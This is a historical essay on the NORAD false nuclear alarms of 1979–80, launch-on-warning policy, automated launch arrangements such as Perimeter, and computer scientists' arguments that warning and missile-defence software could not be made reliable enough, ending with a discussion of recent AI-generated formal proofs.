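In May 1981, the General Accounting Office (GAO) blamed delays in NORAD's computer program on divided management and a 1970 order that NORAD use the military's standard computers, not on the purchasing rules. Buying the computers had taken 34 months, which was normal, but installing, programming and testing them was expected to take another 121 months instead of the usual 30. Eight contractors were working under four separate offices. The standard computers were not designed to process data as it arrived, and NORAD was spending nearly $3 million a year to make the standard software do so.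 It had also put off 49 of its missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity.

NORAD had concluded before the purchase that the standard computers would be inadequate, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of its testimony to Brooks's subcommittee. The Air Force accepted the system anyway in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

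At the hearings on 19 and 20 May, GAO's acting head, Milton Socolar, called the situation at NORAD "very close to critical," while General Hartinger defended the system and pointed to the improvements since the alarms (The Christian Science Monitor, *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told*, 1981). Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's new head of research, agreed with GAO about the computers but testified that the alarms came from "a failure of a chip" and had nothing to do with how the Pentagon bought the computers (House Committee on Government Operations, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981).

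Brooks then brought up a Pentagon request for permission to buy computers, which had needed 135 signatures inside the department. The Pentagon later corrected the record, saying 168 people had handled the request. The senators were evidently right that buying computers could be very slow, although Brooks blamed the Pentagon's paperwork rather than his law.

GAO attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, and thought both preventable. Old computers therefore do not explain the alarms very well either. GAO was less hopeful about preventing sensor errors, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." Its larger concern was whether the computers could do their job at all, including in a real attack.

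The House Committee on Government Operations took up that concern in its final report, *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete* (1982). According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*, the committee welcomed the repairs made after the alarms but warned that similar mishaps could recur, because the computers were badly managed and could not cope with their daily load. They also lacked a reliable power supply. A GAO official told the news agency that the computers had often failed, for example during lightning storms, and had once been out for more than 12 hours. A power failure could cause NORAD to miss an attack, and better human judgment about false alarms would not prevent that. The committee wanted backup power, but Congress had cut the money from the 1982 budget.

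Progress was slow. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, testified that backup power was finally due that November, but that the new computers promised for 1987 would not be ready until at least 1992. He said NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but "false events have not stopped." NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same information.

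### The Soviet complaints

The human-judgment defense was about American officers, but a false alarm could also affect the Soviet Union. Brezhnev had written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." When the United States dismissed his message as inaccurate, the Soviet government replied in December that it had raised a natural concern and had not wanted a polemic. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, partly agreed with the Soviet complaint. He wrote in a memo, quoted by the National Security Archive, that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

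In June 1980, the official Soviet news agency, TASS, said that "during several minutes the world was on the brink of a nuclear war," and that American missiles might have been launched a few minutes later (NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*). This was exaggerated, since a launch required an order from the president, and no conference had reached him. The Soviet government also had a reason to exaggerate. The State Department had worried since November that Moscow would use the alarms to turn Western Europeans against new American nuclear weapons there.

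Soviet officials also brought up the false alarms in private. Gromyko spoke to the American ambassador in Moscow, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie played down the risk, pointing to the "interposition of human judgment" between a false signal and any response.

He could speak only for Americans' judgment. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers who detected an American alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction, much like the spiral Schelling had described. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The declassified American documents show no sign that Soviet forces reacted to any of these alarms. The National Security Archive thinks it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had even noticed the November alarm before the newspapers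 reported it.

### How well did the people judge?

Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had decided that the data were false. They worried most that if stray data came first, officers might not recognize a real attack that followed. They also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and wondered whether officers had enough training to know when to follow the checklist and when to use their own judgment.

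Podvig's reconstruction led him to a more critical conclusion. NORAD reported within about three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing, yet the alarm ran for 33 minutes. He thinks the officers gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers because they had procedures for responding to a warning but none for distrusting the display. On 6 June, they already knew that the computers were producing errors, but SAC still started its engines and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig argues that having a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the assumptions behind the procedures matter more. SAC's procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

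The defenders reasonably answer that the alert lasted longer than it took people to recognize the error, which the Pentagon told reporters in June was three minutes. SAC's standing orders required the engine starts, and keeping crews in their aircraft while technicians looked for a fault was a precaution with little downside. But if the officers were only following orders, the alert isn't much evidence in favor of human judgment either.

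The false alarm of 3 October 1979 is a better test because the people involved disagreed. In his memo that day, Odom described the chilling experience of hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" about a missile that did not exist. The Pentagon's duty officer considered calling the higher-level conference that the rules required, but did not because no second radar had confirmed the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing.

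The officer reached the right judgment by departing from the procedure. This supports the defense of human judgment better than anything that happened in June, although a computer could also have waited for a second radar. The incident also shows that people can be confidently wrong, as NORAD was. If the missile had been real, waiting would have used up most of the four or five minutes Odom thought were left. He did not think calling the president would have helped, because Carter would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made."

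### Was it a near miss?

GAO wrote in 1981 that the alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis," and Bowsher testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Neither gave any evidence. GAO's report lists the alarms but describes nothing like a crisis, and both claims helped the argument for better computers.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" could anyone say the June alarms had brought the country close to unleashing nuclear war. The events of those two days support their conclusion. SAC's bombers never left their parking places, the officers had sensor data that contradicted the warning, and nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president. Even if the bombers had taken off, SAC could have called them back.

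According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that nervous officers might have sent up the bombers, or done something more dangerous, if the same alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. During a test, the satellites would have shown real missiles while the computers reported false ones. Such a coincidence is plausible, because the Soviet training launch that led to a threat assessment conference came only 11 weeks before the alarm of 3 June. Brown meant his "no chance" to cover cases like this too, but his experts had ruled out disaster only from the June events "by themselves."

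## Did anyone propose letting a machine launch?

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, some critics thought the Pentagon was planning to take people out of the decision to launch. *'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), an article in the magazine *Science for the People*, described a system that would leave the decision "entirely to machines," with at most a yes or no from the president. But the National Security Archive has published 34 declassified documents on launch on warning, and its summaries describe no proposal to let a computer fire missiles, though censors removed most of at least one document. Officials wanted the president to be able to fire within minutes, and they argued for two decades about whether that was wise.

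### Accurate missiles and empty silos

The pressure to fire quickly grew as missiles became more accurate. An underground silo protects a missile from anything but a very close hit. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gives this radius as 1,400 meters for an older Soviet missile and 350 meters for a newer one.

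Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 meters. If the warheads scatter randomly around the target, each one's chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^((300 ÷ radius)²), which is 3 percent for the older missile and 40 percent for the newer one. Two of the newer warheads have a 64 percent chance of destroying the silo, and an attacker would need 32 of the older ones to have the same chance.

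Americans called this danger the "window of vulnerability," according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. The submarines at sea would have survived such an attack, but Borning notes that American doctrine required that land-based missiles, bombers and submarines each be able to retaliate. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land, so it had more to fear from accurate missiles.

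Planners could move the missiles around, defend them with interceptors, or fire them before the enemy's warheads arrived. Some supporters of a new mobile missile, the MX, welcomed the false alarms as evidence against the last option, known as launch on warning. After the alarms of June 1980, according to Schaefer, *The Economist* called launch on warning "madness" and concluded that the United States should build the MX.

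### Two decades of doubts

In June 1959, the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. Two years later, McNamara assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles, though he later spoke angrily against launching on warning. In 1962 the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 Minuteman missiles could launch within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert.

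By 1968, SAC's planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarine missiles would explode above the silos and keep the Minuteman missiles from taking off. They thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable." They hoped that better sensors and more "streamlined" procedures for the country's leaders might overcome the objections. This is about as close as the declassified documents come to showing that the military wanted to reduce the president's role.

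Early in the Nixon administration, senators who opposed missile defenses, apparently including Albert Gore Sr., also suggested launch on warning as another way to keep missiles from being destroyed on the ground. The White House wanted to dismiss the suggestion as "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors gave so many false reports.

At arms control talks in 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles before an attack landed. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether anyone should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals." A Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, resented the question and told an American general that a military man ought to know the answer.

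Another American negotiator, Paul Nitze, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but conceded that vulnerable missiles might force the United States into it. The political scientist Paul Bracken expected a government to switch on launch on warning only in a crisis. Borning points out that such a government would be admitting that it doesn't fully trust the warnings, then relying on them when a mistake would be most dangerous.

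Harold Brown, also on the delegation, wanted the capability to launch on warning without necessarily adopting it as a doctrine, because a Soviet attack on the silos would then be "relatively risky and unattractive." Five years later, at a meeting of President Ford's National Security Council, the arms control director, Fred Iklé, called launch on warning "accident prone." Henry Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without the president's authority. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational to the Soviets on this point.

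The official position remained ambiguous. The Air Force planned to launch a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite's warning, to make the capability more credible, but the deputy defense secretary cancelled the demonstration. Reagan's 1981 directive said that Soviet planners should be left with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond to a warning. The launch-under-attack option of October 1979 used only Minutemen, and planners added bombers and submarines in the 1980s. Besides the unreliable warnings, Odom objected that many of the option's targets were silos the Soviets would already have emptied, and that its explosions might destroy American warheads that arrived later. The option still exists, and the Arms Control Association expects it to cover the Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III.

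The documents discuss how to reach a president in time and how to inform him, but they don't discuss doing without one. According to the Pentagon's 1978 study, the tactic would need a quick way to transfer authority to a well-briefed successor if communications with the president failed.

### Garwin's fifty unarmed missiles

The most detailed plan for a largely predetermined launch came from Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, in an article for the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1979–80. As Borning describes it, the plan had five steps:

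1. The government enables the system only if it finds that American submarines have become vulnerable.
2. Several infrared satellites detect a mass launch. Nobody waits for radar data or explosions.
3. The president, or whoever holds the president's authority, judges whether a massive attack is really under way. Officials have settled everything else beforehand.
4. About 50 Minuteman III missiles take off with their warheads unarmed.
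5. A coded signal arms the warheads in flight.

Garwin also considered missiles that would take off armed but accept a signal to disarm, and missiles that nobody could disarm. He hoped a false alarm would never cause a launch. If one did, he wanted the warheads to be unarmed and most of the missiles to still be in their silos.

The unarmed version applies the bombers' fail-safe rule to missiles, so the attack fails if the message is lost. It could also give the president more time to decide. If the American missiles left ten minutes after the Soviet launch, they would still be in flight when the Soviet warheads landed 20 minutes later. The president could in principle wait for the explosions before arming the missiles, if both the president and a transmitter survived.

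Garwin thought the plan added no more risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch than the existing system. His calculation concerned stray signals that a missile might mistake for a launch code. Suppose a missile responds to a single 20-digit code, and lightning or electrical noise produces 1,000 random codes a minute:

- Random codes per year: 1,000 × 525,600 = about 526 million
- Possible codes: 10²⁰
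- Average wait for a match: 10²⁰ ÷ 526 million = about 190 billion years

Garwin expected less than one stray signal a year, and he would have required two codes. He wrote that even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading," because it leaves out everything else that could go wrong. The missiles could receive a genuine code from someone who believed a false alarm. Garwin's plan also lacked dual phenomenology, since all its sensors were infrared satellites. The Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming, could not know that their warheads were unarmed, and might retaliate. Gromyko had raised the same problem about bombers in 1958.

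A rough comparison shows how much the omission matters. Lynn's White House briefing had predicted about one false alarm a year from the new satellite. If only one in a thousand of these led a president to launch and arm the missiles, a mistaken attack would happen about once in 1,000 years. That is rare, but 190 million times as frequent as the accident Garwin calculated.

The plan would have withstood more of the recorded false alarms than Borning's criticism might suggest. It would not have launched in November 1979 or June 1980 if it took its data directly from the satellites, because they had detected nothing. The 1960 alarm occurred when a radar detected the rising moon, and the plan did not use radar. It was vulnerable to false alarms that began in the satellites themselves. According to an account by the science writer Nigel Calder that Schaefer cites, a burning gas pipeline dazzled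 an American warning satellite over Siberia in 1975, and the military suspected a secret Soviet weapon. Nobody mistook the fire for a missile attack, but it might have affected several infrared satellites at once, and it would not have affected a radar.

Schaefer reports that Garwin admitted some chance of error would remain and thought the risk worth taking. He would not have aimed the missiles at Soviet silos, so they would have been useless for a surprise attack on the Soviet missile force.

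### An option, or the only plan?

General Richard Ellis, who commanded Strategic Air Command, told Congress that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain." He valued it because an enemy could never rule out that the United States would use it.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who had also worked at the Pentagon, testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning," because commanders doubted they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He thought the warning system tolerated faults fairly well, but not well enough to justify relying on it so heavily. He later told the National Security Archive that he had practiced launch on warning a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974.

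Both accounts can be true, because Ellis described what a president was free to do and Blair described what the forces had prepared for. If a first strike would wreck the communications needed for retaliation, a president who waited might have no way to order it. The president would still be formally free to wait, but advisers would have a strong reason to press for an immediate launch.

Officials avoided saying which account was closer to the policy. In May 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that MX missiles in existing silos would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack." When senators asked whether this meant the United States was moving toward launch under attack, both refused to answer.

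### Johnson against Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued Weinberger on 29 February 1984, asking the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. The arrival of American cruise missiles in his hometown had prompted the suit, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of military computing, advised him. Neumann (1985) published part of the complaint in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an online digest. Johnson argued that the policy left too little time for "competent judgment" by the president and was "essentially autonomous." He said a computer error could therefore start a war, which would deprive Congress of its power to declare war and the president of command of the armed forces.

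A district court dismissed the suit, and Johnson appealed. The transcript of the Ninth Circuit hearing, *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), shows that at least one judge took the theory seriously. As the judge put it, the decision to strike "would be turned over to a computer," so setting up the system would itself be a decision to go to war. The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether a court should rule on launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision." He argued that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it. A judge replied that appropriating money is not approval.

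Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded that Congress could remove one of the two objections by authorizing the policy, but she maintained that the president would still be delegating power to a machine.

None of this is evidence that a machine had such power. Brisson relied on public statements and did not try to prove what orders the forces were under. She reminded the judges that at this stage they had to treat the facts in the complaint as true.

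Johnson filed a second suit, which a district court dismissed as a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988). It held that Johnson had no standing to sue, because the injury he feared was hypothetical and he shared it with everyone else. His knowledge of computers did not give him standing. The court did not decide whether the case raised a political question or whether launch on warning handed the decision to a computer.

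### Interceptors that could not wait

Brisson had told the judges that Johnson's claim did not cover missile defense, where officials discussed automatic firing much more openly. In 1983 Reagan called for a defense against nuclear missiles. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon got the nickname "Star Wars."

The best time to destroy a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads. This boost phase lasts about five minutes, according to a press clipping from White House files (Reagan Library, 2025). The defense would have to start work "literally within seconds," which would leave no president time to consider the evidence. If it missed the boost phase, it might face as many as 20,000 targets, along with hundreds of thousands of decoys.

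Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee pressed officials on this in April 1984. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said he certainly hadn't told him. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a mistake provoked the Soviets. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, suggested that technology might make it impossible for the president to make a mistake. Biden replied that this convinced him he did not want Cooper running the program.

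An automatic defense would let a computer fire, but usually at missiles rather than cities. If a false alarm triggered nonnuclear interceptors, they might hit nothing, or they might destroy a satellite or a rocket carrying astronauts. Some designs were more dangerous because they used a nuclear explosion in space to power a laser. With any design, Soviet officers might mistake the sudden activity for the start of an attack.

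Some engineers accepted that machines would eventually have this authority. In Neumann's digest, Martin Moore predicted that people would one day give some system "life-and-death authority" over the whole world. Moore had written most of the central software for the Cape Canaveral system that destroys off-course rockets. That system could fail by letting a rocket fall on a town or by blowing up a space shuttle that was flying normally, and nobody could fully test it. He thought its risk was acceptably low, and wanted the best engineers to work on military systems instead of refusing. Other computer scientists disputed that such software could ever be reliable enough.

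### Perimeter

Soviet commanders at first ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were too poor. By the late 1970s, American intelligence believed that up to 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. Blair argued that the policy became central to Soviet strategy, while Podvig maintains that the Soviet Union never adopted it. In March 1983, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov publicly denied that the country was adopting the policy.

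Perimeter, a Soviet system that went into service around the beginning of 1985, was meant to allow retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it. Blair drew public attention to the system in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it, later described it in more detail. In Yarynich's account, the leaders would activate Perimeter during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and the links to the General Staff were down, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could fire command rockets. These rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

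Sources disagree about whether the system included the officers. When an American contractor interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s, one retired general, Varfolomei Korobushin, described a launch that the sensors would trigger automatically. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, said he had helped design an automatic version but the military leadership had rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that people remained in the system. His account is consistent with Surikov's, and the two seem more likely to be right, but Russia has never released the documents that would settle the matter.

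Like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, even a fully automatic Perimeter would have responded only to explosions, so a false warning of missiles could not have set it off. Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted a warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation no longer depended on his survival. Schelling had wanted forces that did not need to launch quickly for the same reason. But Perimeter was secret, like the film's machine, so it could do little to deter an American attack.

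### What was left for a person to decide

Two of these arrangements would have given a machine authority to fire, and only the Soviet one involved launching nuclear missiles at another country.

| Arrangement | What a person decides after the warning | Machine launch authority? |
|---|---|---|
| American launch under attack | Whether to launch, and with which option | No |
| Garwin's plan | Whether a massive attack is under way | No |
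| Defense in the boost phase | Probably nothing | Yes, over interceptors |
| Perimeter, according to Yarynich | Whether to fire the command rockets | No |
| The automatic design Surikov described | Nothing | Yes, but apparently rejected |

Marsh had criticized Bereanu's model for leaving people out, and she found the same fault in Sennott and Crissey's. Their model assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve a false alarm. She was right that no such rule existed, but she didn't answer a subtler objection raised in 1969 by the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. York feared a "preprogrammed President," who would have the authority to refuse but no time to form an independent judgment.

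Garwin's plan comes closest to what York feared. The president would answer a factual question using much the same satellite data as the computer. Calder thought a president might well refuse to launch until warheads had begun exploding, whatever the screens showed. Schaefer called this reluctance "human wisdom" and pointed out that it would defeat the purpose of launch on warning. The policy saves the missiles only if the president acts on the warning, so its planners have a reason to make refusal less likely.

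## Why did computer scientists say no warning system could be reliable enough?

The group that advised Clifford Johnson on his lawsuit, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), made a more general argument against trusting computers with nuclear weapons. Its members pointed out that programmers have to decide in advance what a computer should do in every situation, and nobody can think of every situation. Normally people discover what they forgot by using the system and seeing what goes wrong, but nobody can safely do that with a nuclear crisis.

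### A mailing list at Xerox

CPSR began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group for computer scientists at Stanford and at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, records* (2025). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of the group, names Severo Ornstein as a co-founder. He had started his career on military projects such as SAGE, a computer system for American air defense. The members chose their name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a nonprofit early the next year. They modeled themselves on Physicians for Social Responsibility, doctors who used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war. At its peak in the late 1980s, CPSR had 3,100 members.

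Members disagreed over whether to say that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, wanted to focus on technical limits. An early newspaper advertisement followed his approach, warning that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war."

Outsiders couldn't examine the military's programs, but CPSR members could cite the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 because Hart and Goldwater had published an account of what went wrong. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, relied mainly on their report when he described the alarm of 3 June 1980. Smith also cited the report. Both men used the 1960 moonrise alarm too and repeated doubtful details about it, such as the 99.9 percent certainty in Borning's version and the iceberg in Smith's. Their arguments depend only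 on the basic fact that a radar detected the moon and the system reported missiles.

### The case nobody wrote down

Borning listed six sources of computer failure: broken hardware, badly designed hardware, badly designed software, coding mistakes, operators' mistakes, and errors in the specification, which is the description of what the system should do. He attributed the June 1980 alarms to a design error as well as a broken part, because the messages lacked standard error checks.

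Engineers have good defenses against most of these problems. They can buy better parts, add error checks and divide a program into pieces small enough to understand. Borning thought errors in the specification were the worst because the other defenses depend on the specification being correct. Testers check a program against the specification, so if its writers forgot to account for the moon, the testers probably will too.

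Such omissions can be very simple. The Gemini V spacecraft came down 100 miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. In 1979, five nuclear reactors shut down after someone discovered a mistake in a program that predicted how they would withstand earthquakes. The program should have ignored the signs of certain numbers when adding them, but it included them, so 6 and −5 would have given 1 instead of 11. Borning was unsure whether to blame the program or the specification, since there was probably no separate specification to check.

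Programs become reliable mostly because people use them, find the errors and fix them. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of fixes introduce a new error. If so, clearing 100 errors takes about 125 to 200 fixes, including those that correct errors introduced by earlier fixes. The program still improves as long as people keep finding the errors.

Borning acknowledged that a warning system gets plenty of ordinary use, which quickly reveals problems like the rising moon. However, the system also had to work when American and Soviet forces were both on high alert, which had never happened as far as the public knew. Nobody would arrange a series of severe crises to find the remaining errors.

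Even in peacetime, testing cannot establish that a very rare failure is rare enough. If disastrous false alarms occur at random, we would need to run a system for about 3,000 years without one to be 95 percent confident that it produces them less than once in 1,000 years. A system that averaged one every 1,000 years would still have a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of getting through 3,000 years without any.

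Backups help when a part breaks, but they also make the system more complicated. The computer arrangement meant to make the first space shuttle safe caused a fault that delayed its launch at the last minute. The shuttle carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running different software. A change meant to correct an earlier timing error had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when they were switched on.

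Backups can also fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in one cable tray disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Because of such failures, Borning distrusted very low failure probabilities that assume systems fail independently. Marsh relied on that assumption when she calculated a wait of 19,500 years for two false alarms to coincide.

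### Why crises worried Borning more than chips

Borning thought the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles during the alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the procedures gave people enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. He thought the American and Soviet forces together had enough human checks in calm times to cope with one mistake, and perhaps a few. But he worried that an error might come during a crisis, when officers would be less willing to dismiss it.

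Their reluctance would be reasonable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a convincing false alarm occurs in one hour out of 10,000. In peacetime, the chance of a real attack in any given hour might be one in 100 million, so a convincing alarm is 10,000 times more likely to be false than true. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 10,000 each hour. An alarm that looked the same on the screen would then be as likely to be true as false.

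Borning took a historical example from Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports:

| Report | What was happening |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet fighters over Syria | An escort for the Syrian president |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | A mechanical failure |
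| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A scheduled exercise |

General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination of reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack. This supports Borning's point that unrelated events can look like a pattern when people already expect war. It is weaker evidence against computers, because the danger came from how people would interpret the reports.

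Warning times were also shrinking. The Pershing II missiles the United States was placing in Europe could reach their Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less, so Soviet officers might not have the time that had helped the Americans in 1980. Small confusions matter more when time is short. Borning repeats a story from the journalist Daniel Ford about the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations, who tried to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon. When he picked it up, nothing happened, because he didn't know he had to dial 0 for the operator.

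### What a proof of correctness proves

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a conference of physicians in Budapest, argued that people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved the launch systems correct. Computer scientists had been developing ways to prove mathematically that a program is correct, which might take the place of testing where testing is impossible, and the Pentagon was paying for much of the work.

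A specification states the result the programmer wants, and a program lists the steps for getting it. A proof of this kind shows that any computer that follows the steps will meet the specification.

Smith's example is a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification asks for two numbers whose product is the original number. The programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof that the program meets its specification is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. Even with 1 excluded, the program could still answer −1 and −14.

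Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and a model between them. The model is a simplified picture of the world, and programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model. A proof deals with the connection between the computer and the model. So does a simulation, because its designers build the simulated world from the same model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of the connection between the model and the world.

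The moonrise alarm fits this diagram well. If Thule's equipment timed each echo from the latest pulse, its model included the assumption that every echo came from that pulse. Even with a mathematical proof that it correctly converted every delay into a distance, the program would still have made the moon appear as close as a missile and raised the alarm.

Proofs might have helped more with some of the later alarms. Borning mentions that engineers were already proving that information in a secure computer could not flow in the wrong direction, and keeping a simulation off a live display is a similar problem.

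| False alarm | What someone might have proved | Would this have prevented the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | The program calculates distances as specified | No |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Test data cannot reach the live display | Perhaps, if the real connections matched those in the proof |
| Failed chip, 1980 | Messages match the main computer's results while the hardware works | No, unless the specification also required error checks |

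### Parnas leaves the Star Wars panel

David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the military for years, made a similar case against President Reagan's proposed missile defense. He was one of nine scientists the Pentagon was paying $1,000 a day to advise on its computers, according to Mohr (1985), *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, which were published as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

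Parnas described programming as trial and error. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defense would have to work the first time, in a battle too short for anyone to repair the software. Its programmers would also have to describe the enemy's missiles and decoys in advance, although the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.

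Parnas did not expect new methods to solve the reliability problem. The artificial intelligence of the time often relied on rules copied from human experts, and he doubted that anybody was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight. The proofs of correctness he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and he said long proofs are unreliable when only the author reads them.

Parnas was mainly describing a missed attack, in which the defense lets missiles through. A false alarm could instead activate the defense, which might prompt alerts on both sides. The program's director, James Abrahamson, suggested reducing this risk by putting important parts of the defense under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning made the same objection he had made to launch on warning, that a crisis was the worst time for a mistake.

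John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were exaggerating what could be concluded from computer science. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) compared missile defense with AT&T's telephone switching software, which had worked well from the start. The telephone program had 50 million lines and 14,000 connections between its nodes. The missile defense was expected to need 6 to 10 million lines and about 4,500 connections. McCarthy proposed proving parts of the missile software correct and testing it in simulated battles harsher than a real one. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from his computer files, adds that no principle of computer science limits the number of correct lines people can write.

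McCarthy was right that no such principle exists. But Parnas concluded that nobody could have good reason to trust the program before using it, which would be true even if the program were perfect. The telephone comparison is also weaker than it looks, because AT&T knew from experience what telephone calls were like and its customers weren't trying to defeat the switches. A simulated battle can include more missiles than a real one, but it can't include tricks that its designers haven't imagined.

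Another Pentagon panel, the Eastport Study Group, suggested dividing the defense into battle stations that did not need close coordination. Borning replied that each station would then have to do the whole job itself, so the problems of complexity and testing would remain. The stations would also affect each other in battle. For example, the noise from one station destroying a warhead could confuse another's sensors.

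### Does it matter that proofs have become much longer?

Smith remarked in passing that proofs could handle programs of "up to several hundred" lines, a limit that is now far out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

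Nobody has to read these proofs, which addresses Parnas's worry about their length. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof. He expects AI to make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.

Smith's main point still holds, because these proofs also depend on a model. They cover inputs of less than 64 megabytes on a modeled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that a program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. Even with such a proof, Thule's program would have reported the moon as a missile attack.

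Claude also proved a stronger result, that zlib, the data compression code in the Linux operating system, follows its published specification. People invented that format, so their specification defines what counts as correct, but nobody can write a document that specifies what every object in the sky will look like to a radar.

Proofs that took little effort to produce could still help indirectly. To prove anything about Thule's program, someone would have had to write down an assumption such as "no object more than 3,000 nautical miles away returns a detectable echo." A radar engineer could then have checked it against the moon. Smith agreed that trying to prove a program correct often exposes careless assumptions, but he saw no reason to think it would have exposed this one. He may have been too pessimistic, though the check would still have depended on someone thinking of the moon.

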